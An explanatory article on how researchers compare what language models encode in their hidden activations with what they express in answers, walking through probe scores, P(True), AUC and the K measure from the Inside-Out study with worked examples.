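# Comparing what a language model knows internally with what it expresses: how to make the two scores comparable

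## How internal and expressed knowledge are scored

Hidden knowledge is information that a language model's internal computations contain but its answers do not show. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers usually test what a model knows by asking it questions and grading its answers. In the 2020s, they also began training small classifiers to tell, from the numbers the network computes while processing a question, whether an answer is correct. These classifiers often do better than the model's own answers, which is the basis for the claim that language models know more than they say.

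Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the two methods on three sets of questions and two models. The classifier scored higher in all six pairings, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point to more than twenty. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, formally defined hidden knowledge and reported it in all three models they tested. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argued from a test of logical deduction that most of such a gap comes from a badly placed cut-off on the model's output scores, which already contain the information needed to close it.

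Each of these findings is a difference between two scores, and either score can change for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Understanding how requires knowing where in the model each score comes from.

### From question to answer

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write each layer's work as an addition:

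h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward update comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. The running total h at each layer is the model's hidden state, also called its hidden activations.

After the last layer, the model rescales h and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over the vocabulary. The model then samples a token from this distribution, or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*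 (2024) describes the same process for transformers, the family that includes nearly all current language models.

A researcher can look for knowledge in a model's hidden activations, logits, token probabilities or finished text, each of which contains less information than the one before. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models an image and asked for a one-word reply on whether it contained a certain object. Linear classifiers on the best hidden layer recovered almost everything about the scene, including the colours of background objects that the question never mentioned. The logits of "Yes" and "No" held mainly information about things that altered the reply, such as noise in the image, and the reply itself held a single bit.

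When a decoder may choose only between YES and NO, its answer depends on one number computed from the final hidden state. Villuri and colleagues apply a standard result in statistics to show that the best possible prediction of the truth cannot improve from hidden state to number to answer. An ideal classifier reading the final hidden state therefore predicts the truth at least as well as the answer does, but a real classifier, trained on limited data, can do worse. The guarantee also covers only a single run of the model. A second prompt that asks the model to check its answer starts a new computation, which may produce more information about the truth.

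*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares scoring methods on the same 1,000 logic puzzles, which have three possible labels (true, false, unknown). For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, a classifier on the hidden state just before the answer reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on puzzles of the kind it was trained on. Using the logits of the three labels at that same position gave 57.3 per cent, and using the probability of the full answer string gave 33.3 per cent, the same as guessing.

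### The internal score

A scoring function is any rule that uses the model to assign a number to a question and a candidate answer, where a higher number means the answer is more likely correct. An internal score is computed from the model's hidden activations, usually by a probe, a small classifier that is nearly always linear and is trained on labelled examples while the language model stays frozen. The probe is commonly a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

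*LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical method. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own generations where possible. It runs each question and answer through the model, records the hidden state at the last token, and trains one probe per layer. It then uses a separate development set to choose which layer's probe to apply to the test questions, and reports that probe's average score on the correct test answers alone. This is a weak measure because a probe that gave every answer 0.9 would look excellent, so the measure must also include the scores on incorrect answers.

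The test questions must also cover facts the probe did not see in training, or it could score well by memorisation. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that no one asked about in training was an answer in the test, and that no one asked about in the test was an answer in training. This was necessary because, if A and B are married, knowing the answer to "Who is A married to?" also gives the answer to "Who is B married to?"

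They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model already answered correctly. If the correct answers came mainly from questions the model knows and the incorrect ones mainly from questions it doesn't, the probe might learn to detect familiar questions, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. They described this as a risk and did not test whether it occurred in their setting.

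Even if a probe passes all these checks, its accuracy shows only that the information is available in the activations, not whether the model uses it when it answers.

### The expressed scores

An expressed score uses only what the model outputs, meaning its text or its token probabilities. Some papers call it external.

The simplest way to score expressed knowledge is free generation, in which the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options, and a grader marks it. The score depends heavily on the grader. Gekhman and colleagues found that exact string matching recognised only 19 to 40 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, because it rejects other wordings of the same name. A second language model, given the reference answer, recognised nearly all of them.

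Answer probability, written P(a|q), is the probability that the model would generate answer a when asked question q. It is a product over the tokens of the answer:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so longer answers tend to score lower even when they are correct. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the n-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This can change how the answers rank. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The raw probability was 0.012 for "Volvo" and 0.001 for "BMW Group", but after normalisation the wrong answer, "BMW Group", scored higher, at 0.114 against 0.110.

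Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the "True" option. It measures how readily the model accepts an answer, while answer probability measures how readily the model produces one. The two scores can differ, so a study that reports only answer probability may classify knowledge as hidden when a single follow-up question would have brought it out.

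The logit margin is the difference between the raw scores of two answer words, for instance the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. If this margin is positive, the model answers YES when forced to choose between the two words. Two claims that both receive a YES may still have very different margins, such as 0.2 and 6. In free generation the model can also write something other than YES or NO, so forced-choice and free-form accuracy can differ on the same questions.

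### Outcome measures and what guessing earns

An outcome measure is needed to turn a list of scores into a result. The result expected from guessing depends on the measure and on the candidate set, which is the list of possible answers to one question that a score has to tell apart.

| Measure | What it counts | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold | Candidates that fall on the right side of a fixed cut-off | 0.5 if half the candidates are correct |
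| Top-1 accuracy | Questions whose highest-scored candidate is correct | 1/n with one correct answer among n |
| AUC | Pairs of one correct and one incorrect item in which the correct one scores higher | 0.5 |
| K | The same pairs, but only within one question, then averaged over questions | 0.5 |
| K* | Questions in which every such pair is in the right order | 1/n with one correct answer among n, lower with more |
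| Free generation | Questions for which the model writes a correct answer | Near zero |

Accuracy at a threshold is the only score-based measure that needs a cut-off, usually 0.5 for a probability and 0 for a logit margin. A bad cut-off gives low accuracy even when the scores rank the examples well. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter model chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 examples in one harder set of puzzles. Adding one constant to every "true" score and another to every "false" score raised accuracy from 33.3 to 60.2 per cent. This correction used no correct labels, only the knowledge that the three answers were equally common.

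The 0.5 for accuracy also depends on balance. If nine candidates in ten are incorrect, a rule that rejects everything earns 0.9.

AUC (area under the curve, often written AUROC) avoids both problems. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off and works even if one score runs from 0 to 1 and another from −20 to 5. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUC to compare confidence scores because they are on different scales.

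The chance level for a question with n options is 1/n, and *MyCulture* (2025) gives the usual case of one in four. In practice, this is a lower limit on what a model can score by guessing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) showed that models can often pick the right option in popular benchmarks from clues in the options, without seeing the question. Free generation offers no such clues, and its chance level is near zero. That level still varies a little with the number of possible answers, which is about 200 for a capital city and billions for someone's spouse.

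The same raw accuracy can mean different things depending on the number of options. Kadavath and colleagues rescaled accuracies so that chance became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1. On that scale, 50 per cent becomes 0 with two options and 0.44 with ten. This kind of mismatch occurs in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which has a probe choose among ten cultures, where guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, but asks the model itself to write down a name.

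### Pooled and within-question ranking

AUC and K both count pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. K uses only pairs from the same question, but a pooled AUC combines the candidates from all questions, so it also compares a correct answer to one question with an incorrect answer to another.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use two questions with ten responses each to show how pooling responses across questions can inflate AUC. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten score 0. The pooled data contain 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. In 81 of them, the correct response comes from the first question and the incorrect one from the second, so the correct one scores higher. The incorrect response scores higher in one pair, and the other 18 are ties that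 count as half a point each. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.9, because the score separates the easy question from the hard one. Within each question, every response has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5 and the score cannot distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of token-level certainty on five models. In every case, certainty predicted which questions a model tends to get right better than it separated right from wrong responses to one question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of extracting a model's confidence, averaged over nine models and four datasets. The method with the smallest calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and actual success rate) had the model output only 0 or 1. It ranked 52.2 per cent of within-question pairs correctly, little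 better than chance. P(True) had six times the calibration error but ranked 62.3 per cent correctly.

The ranking of candidate answers within each question is better evidence of whether a model knows a particular fact than an AUC pooled across questions, because knowing who wrote a book means preferring the right author to the wrong ones. A pooled AUC can be higher because a probe detects easy questions. It can also be lower because an expressed score is generally higher on some questions than on others, even if it ranks every question's candidates perfectly.

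Within-question measures differ in how they weight questions and score ties. K weights every question equally, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues weight every pair equally, so questions with many mixed responses count for more. K gives no credit for ties, whereas Zhou and colleagues give half credit, so a score that was the same for every candidate would get 0 on K and 0.5 on their version. Expressed probabilities that cluster near 1 can lose points on K because of ties.

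### Conditions for a fair comparison

An internal and an expressed score are comparable when the following hold:

- Both cover the same questions.
- Both score the same candidates for each question.
- The same outcome measure turns both into a result.
- The chance level of that measure on that candidate set is known.
- Both sides had comparable fitting. If the probe learned from labelled examples, the expressed score gets something from them too, at least a fitted cut-off.
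- The study states how it expresses the gap: in points (the absolute gap) or as a percentage of the expressed score (the relative gap).

The easiest difference to overlook is that the probe has been fitted to examples, because training a probe feels like measurement. Liu and colleagues pointed out that their probes had learned from many examples, while the model answered without any. When they trained the smaller model, GPT2-XL, on correct question-answer pairs and asked it again, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on one question set, 4.0 higher on another, and 1.7 lower on the third.

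### One set of scores, three results

Suppose a probe and P(True) both score two candidates for each of four questions. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Candidate | Internal score | Expressed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra (correct) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | Sydney | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot (correct) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| | Jane Austen | 0.40 | 0.80 |
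| Longest river in France | Loire (correct) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| | Seine | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Composer of *Rusalka* | Dvořák (correct) | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| | Smetana | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe accepts three of the four correct answers and rejects three of the four incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 0.75. P(True) is above 0.5 for all eight candidates, so it accepts them all, for an accuracy of 0.50.

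The pooled AUC compares each of the four correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones, which makes sixteen pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in ten of them. In the other six, either the incorrect answer is Sydney, which the probe scores above every correct answer, or the correct answer is Dvořák, which it scores above only one incorrect answer, Smetana. P(True) also ranks ten pairs correctly, but its errors have a different cause. All its scores for the first question run high, so, for example, Sydney at 0.90 outscores George Eliot at 0.85.

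P(True) ranks the correct answer first in every question, so its K is 1. The probe gets 0.75 because it ranks the wrong answer first in the Australia question. Top-1 accuracy gives the same scores here because each question has only two candidates.

| Measure | Internal | Expressed | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
| K | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

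A paper that reported only the first row would conclude that the model has hidden knowledge, while one that reported only the last would conclude that the model's own output ranks answers better than the probe does. Even the gap in the first row halves if both scores use their best cut-offs for these eight candidates. A cut-off of 0.62, for instance, raises P(True)'s accuracy to 0.625, while no cut-off raises the probe's above 0.75.

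## Ranking one list of answers two ways: the Inside-Out study

Gekhman and colleagues used a probe and three expressed scores to rate the same candidate answers to the same questions, then applied one formula to all four sets of ratings. They first defined knowledge, because earlier researchers had hinted at hidden knowledge without stating what would demonstrate it.

### One definition for both sides

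Gekhman and colleagues point out that a single reply is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact, because the reply can change with the wording of the question or the decoding method. Greedy decoding can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher probability overall. A correct reply doesn't prove full knowledge either, since a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should recognise both "NYC" and "New York City" as correct.

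They therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Empire State Building, location, New York City. Its plausible answers are all the names of all entities of the same type as the object (here, cities), and its correct answers are all the names of the object itself. Each correct answer forms a pair with each plausible incorrect one. For a question q and a scoring function S:

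K(q) = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of pairs)

K = the average of K(q) over all phrasings of the question

K* = 1 if K = 1, otherwise 0

Suppose the candidates are NYC, New York City, Boston, Chicago and Philadelphia. The two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If a score ranks them NYC, Boston, New York City, Chicago, Philadelphia, only Boston and New York City are in the wrong order. Five of the six pairs are right, so K is 0.83 and K* is 0. Grading only the top answer would count the fact as known.

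Like AUC, K depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed from a probe's outputs or from products of token probabilities. K is always computed for a chosen scoring function. It measures internal knowledge if that function reads hidden states and expressed knowledge if it uses only token probabilities, and the rest of the calculation is the same. Under the definition, a scoring function with trainable parts, such as a probe, must not be trained on the fact in question.

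K excludes implausible answers, so a score could in theory rank a meaningless string above the right city and still get a K of 1. Gekhman and colleagues give an extended definition that sets K to 0 in such a case. They consider this unlikely with any reasonable score and leave the extended definition out of the main analysis.

### The test for hidden knowledge

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score T passes this test:

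mean K with T > (highest mean K with any expressed score) + Δ

The means are taken over all the facts, and Δ is a margin that rules out insignificant differences. Because the test uses the highest expressed result, a researcher can't make hidden knowledge appear by comparing a good probe with a weak expressed score. The maximum is taken after averaging, so one expressed score has to do well over the whole set of facts. Picking the best expressed score for each question would require the labels.

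Gekhman and colleagues used a significance test to set Δ. For each model and relation, they shuffled the test questions, split them into 50 groups of about equal size, and computed K in each group for the probe and for the best expressed score. They compared the two sets of values with a paired t-test, using a cut-off of p < 0.05. They picked the best expressed score by its results on these same test questions, which slightly favours the expressed side. The t-test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for chance in training the probe or for the possibility that a different prompt would have produced a better expressed score.

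### Questions, candidates and labels

The study used three open, instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Larger models would have needed more computing power, because the method scores hundreds of thousands of answers per model.

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset built by filling fixed templates with entries from the Wikidata knowledge base. The researchers judged its 24 relations by two criteria. The answer had to be hard to guess, which excluded capitals and professions. It also had to have only one correct level of detail, which excluded birthplaces, since a city, a state and a country could all be right. Five relations met both criteria, but the researchers dropped one of them, "child", because it overlaps with "spouse".

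| Relation | Question | Test questions: Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Who is X married to? | 445 | 400 | 425 |
| Record label | What music label is X represented by? | 447 | 430 | 442 |
| Manufacturer | Which company is X produced by? | 430 | 412 | 421 |
| Author | Who is the author of X? | 448 | 441 | 447 |
| Total | | 1,770 | 1,683 | 1,735 |

Nobody can list every person who might be someone's spouse, and random names would mostly be absurd answers that any score could reject. The researchers therefore let each model supply its own wrong answers. For every question, they took the greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. By the end, new samples added almost nothing to the list. For example, on questions about authors, Mistral's last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the share of total probability that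 the list covered. The samples lacked the reference answer for 64 per cent of questions, so the researchers added it by hand. This raises the probe's K much more than the K of answer probability.

The definition of K also covers all phrasings of each question. To save computation, the study used only one phrasing, so its K describes how a model ranks answers to that particular wording.

A second language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each candidate was correct. The researchers chose it because it was larger than the models under test and came from a different family. Their prompt had it check, in order, whether the reference answer was of the right type, whether the proposed answer was, and whether both named the same entity, and then repeat the last check. If the judge reported an error on any candidate, the researchers removed the whole question, since deleting single answers could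 have distorted the list.

The researchers then checked the judge by hand. Incorrect answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a random sample of 1,000 would have contained only about 16 correct ones. They instead labelled 540 answers that the judge had accepted and 540 that it had rejected, none of them an exact match with the reference, and weighted the results to match the true proportions. The share of accepted answers that were correct ranged from 91 per cent for manufacturers to 100 per cent for record labels.

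All 540 rejections were also right, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be about 0.5 per cent. The judge rejected about 311,000 answers to the spouse questions, so that rate would mean about 1,600 correct answers labelled as wrong, compared with the 3,600 or so it accepted. Each wrong label counts against any score that ranks the answer properly, so these errors would lower K for both scores, and probably more for the better one. They would affect K* most, because one wrong label can turn a 1 into a 0, which is why Gekhman and colleagues made K their main measure.

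### Three expressed scores and one probe

The expressed scores were answer probability, its length-normalised version and P(True). To score an answer that the model had never sampled, the researchers wrote out the text as if the model had given that answer, ran it through the model once and read off the token probabilities. They computed P(True) as the probability that the model replies "A" (correct) rather than "B" (incorrect), counting only those two replies. They also asked the models for a confidence number, on scales from 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, but dropped this method because the numbers ranked answers poorly.

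The probe is a logistic regression trained on 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, whose greedy answer matched the reference exactly. The researchers took this match as a sign that the model knew the answer, although some matches could be lucky guesses. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the correct example. To get an incorrect one, they sampled 200 more answers at temperature 2, which makes unlikely answers more common, and picked a wrong one at random.

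Several earlier studies used invented wrong answers instead of the model's own. The model usually assigns low probability to invented answers, so a probe can separate them from correct ones by learning which answers are likely under the model. That shortcut is less useful when the wrong answers come from the model itself.

The researchers used a development set of about 190 questions to choose the probe's layer. The probe performed nearly as well when trained on 1,000 questions as on 2,000, so more examples of the same kind would probably not have helped. It also made little difference whether the model read the answer as its own reply or as a proposal to verify.

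### Results

The probe had a higher average K than every expressed score in all 12 setups (three models, four relations), and every difference was significant. The same was true of K*. The average relative gap in K was 40 per cent overall, 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama, which would put Mistral at about 49 per cent if the three models are weighted equally.

A 40 per cent relative gap could mean 0.60 for the best expressed score and 0.84 for the probe, a difference of 24 points. On Google's research site, Gekhman and colleagues call this an "average gap of 40%", without the word "relative", so readers may think it means 40 points. Because K can't exceed 1, the 57 per cent gap for Gemma means that, in at least one relation, its best expressed score ordered no more than 64 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

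The researchers excluded about 8 per cent of questions from the average because every sampled answer was correct, which left no pairs to compare. They mention that they could have set K to 1 for these questions instead. In the example above, that would give about 0.63 for the expressed score and 0.85 for the probe, and the relative gap would fall from 40 to 35 per cent.

P(True) was the best of the expressed scores in every setup, so every published gap is between the probe and P(True). For Llama, the gap between the probe and either version of answer probability was considerably larger. If the study had used only answer probability, Llama would have appeared to have far more hidden knowledge.

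In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) offer an explanation of why models can recognise answers they rarely produce. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested after every pass through the data whether each model could name the answer and whether it could judge a proposed one. The models consistently learned to judge answers first, and for a while they could do so well above chance while producing almost none of the answers themselves. Further training on unrelated facts made their ability to produce answers collapse, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. P(True) can therefore detect facts that answer probability misses.

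The same experiments also show a weakness of verification. After the researchers trained the models on a new answer to a factual question, the models gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. A model that accepts two rival answers can still rank them correctly, but only if it is more confident in the right one.

Some of Gemma's larger gap, 57 per cent, may come from difficulty with the prompt format. The prompts for Llama and Mistral put general instructions in a separate slot, which Gemma 2 doesn't have. For the answering prompt, Gekhman and colleagues first joined the instructions and the rest of the prompt into one message, but this didn't work well enough, so they wrote a new prompt for Gemma. For P(True) they used the joined message, and they didn't report whether a prompt written for Gemma would have done better.

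### One probe against all expressed scores

The test requires one internal score to beat every expressed score, so the two sides need different amounts of evidence. Gekhman and colleagues argue that one probe is enough because they wanted to establish whether hidden knowledge exists. They call the space of possible internal scores vast and don't try to find the best one. If a simple linear probe passes the test, a better one would pass by a wider margin. For the same reason, they also leave open whether they chose training questions in the best way.

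The probe's K is thus a lower bound on the knowledge that someone could read from the activations. A non-linear classifier, or one that combined several layers, might extract more. The bound holds only if the training and test questions share no facts.

To prove that no expressed score matches the probe, the study would have to try all of them, but it tried only three. The 40 per cent gap is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum, because a better probe would raise it and a better expressed score would lower it.

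The researchers also put more work into the probe. They used the training and development sets only for the internal score, training the probe on 4,000 labelled answers to questions of the same four types as those in the test. The P(True) prompt contained no examples, whereas *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), following Kadavath and colleagues, gives the model six worked examples before asking for a judgement.

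Worked examples might not have changed much, however. P(True) in Inside-Out compares only two letters, so it is a function of their logit margin:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit of A − logit of B))

This function always rises with the margin, so the two rank answers identically, apart from ties that rounding creates near 0 and 1. Shifting all margins by the same amount therefore doesn't change K. Similarly, in the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, four worked examples mainly moved the margins towards the cut-off and largely preserved their order.

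The same identity limits what Villuri and colleagues' main result implies for Inside-Out. They found that an untrained logit margin came within 0.008 AUC of the probe for an 8-billion-parameter model. Inside-Out had in effect used a logit margin too, and the probe still outperformed it by 14 per cent or more on average for each model. Their logic task supplied all the premises in the prompt, while the questions in Inside-Out required the model to retrieve a name from memory. They also pooled their questions, while Inside-Out ranked answers within each question. Either difference could explain why the margin nearly matched the probe only in their study.

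An expressed score would have to rank the answers differently to do better on Inside-Out's questions. For example, the model could reason before it judges, or a researcher could combine the results of several prompts.

Taken literally, "any expressed score" includes classifiers trained on the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so someone with all the probabilities could generally recover the last hidden state, up to rescaling, and train the same linear classifier on it. The only hidden knowledge would then be information that an earlier layer contains and the last layer has lost. The test is useful in practice because researchers consider a limited set of expressed scores, such as those a user could obtain by asking, and its result depends on that set.

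### Follow-ups since late 2025

Most follow-up studies have looked for better ways to get knowledge out of the model. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four relations, with 250 questions each, and adds 1,000 harder factual questions. The study tested three models whose reasoning mode a user can switch on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. For each mode, it estimated the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases, even though most of the questions needed no reasoning steps.

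Part of the gain didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and its accuracy on the four relations rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Much of the rest came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. The researchers interpreted the gains as support for Inside-Out, because reasoning brings out facts that the model almost never samples without it. But an answer that appears after reasoning is expressed knowledge. All of Inside-Out's expressed scores came from a model that answered or judged immediately, so a model that reasons first may express some of the knowledge they missed. *Thinking to Recall* didn't use a probe, so it doesn't show whether a probe would still outperform such a model.

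*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Inside-Out, uses no internal scores and calls it an open question how reliably such methods show that a model has stored a fact. It tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can also answer four plain questions about it, two in each direction (which band played its first gig at a certain club, and where that band played its first gig). In an August summary of the same title, Calderon and Yona (2026) report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent.

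Calderon and colleagues conclude that the right prompt may bring out the knowledge that, in Inside-Out, seems accessible only through a model's internals. If so, that knowledge does not count as hidden, because a score obtained by prompting is an expressed score. Their evidence is indirect, because the passage before a fact contains information that a bare question lacks, and because they did not compare their prompts with a probe on the same facts. Their results do show that larger models also fail to recall stored facts, not only small ones like the three in Inside-Out.

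Two other studies looked for knowledge in the model's output probabilities. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among its high-probability candidates. Its measure, Hits@k, counts these cases as knowledge and detects much more knowledge than ordinary marking.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27 per cent relative to the starting level. The trained models also correctly answered 6 to 13 per cent of the questions for which the correct answer had not appeared once in 128 samples before training. With 256 samples per question, however,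 the untrained models could usually produce the facts that training had unlocked, so most of these facts had been improbable in the output rather than absent from it. There was no real improvement on SimpleQA, a dataset of very hard questions.

According to Villuri and colleagues, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) presents a method that finds separate parts of the hidden state for what the model knows and what it will choose, and aligns them as the model answers. This could turn an internal advantage into better answers, which Inside-Out did more simply by letting the probe choose among the sampled answers.

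A smaller group of studies examines what the probe detects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) traced how models process correct facts and errors that rest on a strong association with the subject, and found nearly the same internal mechanism for both. It concluded that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether the answer is true. Inside-Out's results give some reason to doubt the strongest version of this claim. The wrong candidates in Inside-Out were the models' own errors, presumably including many based on such associations, yet the probe ranked correct answers above them more often than P(True) did. The claim could still explain many of the pairs that the probe ranked wrongly.

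Comparing pairs of answers within each question rules out the explanation that the probe detects easy questions, but the probe can still use clues in the answers themselves. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to reasoning problems and to models that pass a text through the same layers several times. Its probe scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74 per cent of pairs. In one set of 237 pairs, however, the correct response usually stated its final answer later than the incorrect one. The probe ranked 76 per cent of pairs correctly when the incorrect response stated its answer first, but only 52 per cent, about chance, in the others, so it had apparently learned something about timing.

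Inside-Out's answers are single names, so timing can't explain its results, though a name's length, form or fame might. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) raises a related doubt about the source of the signal. It distinguishes between information any model could extract from the question and information found only in the tested model's own states. Only the second kind would support the claim that a model knows more than it expresses.

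## How the list of candidate answers changes the gap

Inside-Out used every score to rate the same candidate answers, which is one condition of a fair comparison. A shared list can still favour one score over another, and adding or removing a single candidate can change the size of the gap. One of the study's questions has few enough candidates to check this by hand.

### Six candidates for one question

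The question is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" B58 is the name of a Volvo bus, but BMW also makes an engine called B58. In 1,000 samples, Gemma 2 9B gave one correct answer, "Volvo", and several wrong ones. It never gave the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", so Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand. These are the scores they published:

| Candidate | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
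|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct, added) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. P(a|q) ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" below all four, so it ranks three pairs correctly and K is 3/8, or 0.375. Length normalisation also moves "BMW Group" above "Volvo", which lowers K to 0.25. P(True) ranks two pairs correctly for "Volvo" and three for "Volvo Buses", so its K is 0.625. The probe scores both correct answers above every wrong one, so its K is 1, though "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group". The gap in K between the probe and P(True),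 the best expressed score, is 0.375.

P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and K gives no credit for ties. If a tie counted as half a win, P(True) would win 5.5 of the eight pairs, its K would rise to 0.688, and the gap would shrink to 0.312. The probe has no ties on this question, so giving no credit for ties lowers only P(True)'s K.

### The same scores on other lists

The scores in the table stay the same if the list changes, because each candidate is scored separately. K does not.

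| Candidate list | Pairs | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe | Gap to best expressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 8 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Without "BMW" | 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Without "Volvo Buses" | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Only "Volvo" and "BMW engines" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing "Volvo Buses" from the list doubles the K of P(a|q), where that answer lost all four of its pairs, and lowers the K of P(True), where it won three of the four. P(a|q) then replaces P(True) as the best expressed score. Someone who tested only the answers that Gemma sampled would therefore report a smaller gap. They would also conclude that Gemma is better at producing the answer than at judging it, but the full list shows the opposite.

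If the list contains only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", every score is perfect and the gap disappears. Gekhman and colleagues use this pair to explain why they needed a large set of answers.

### Easy and hard wrong answers

The gap disappears in the last row because both sides find the pair easy. Suppose that a share e of all pairs is so easy that the probe and the expressed score both rank them correctly. Then for each score:

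K = e + (1 − e) × K on the remaining pairs

The e cancels when one K is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

gap = (1 − e) × gap on the remaining pairs

If the gap is 0.30 on the hard pairs and a researcher adds nine easy pairs with no gap for each hard one, the overall gap falls to 0.03. In the Volvo question, P(True) and the probe both rank five of the eight pairs correctly, and only the probe ranks the other three correctly, so the gap is 3/8.

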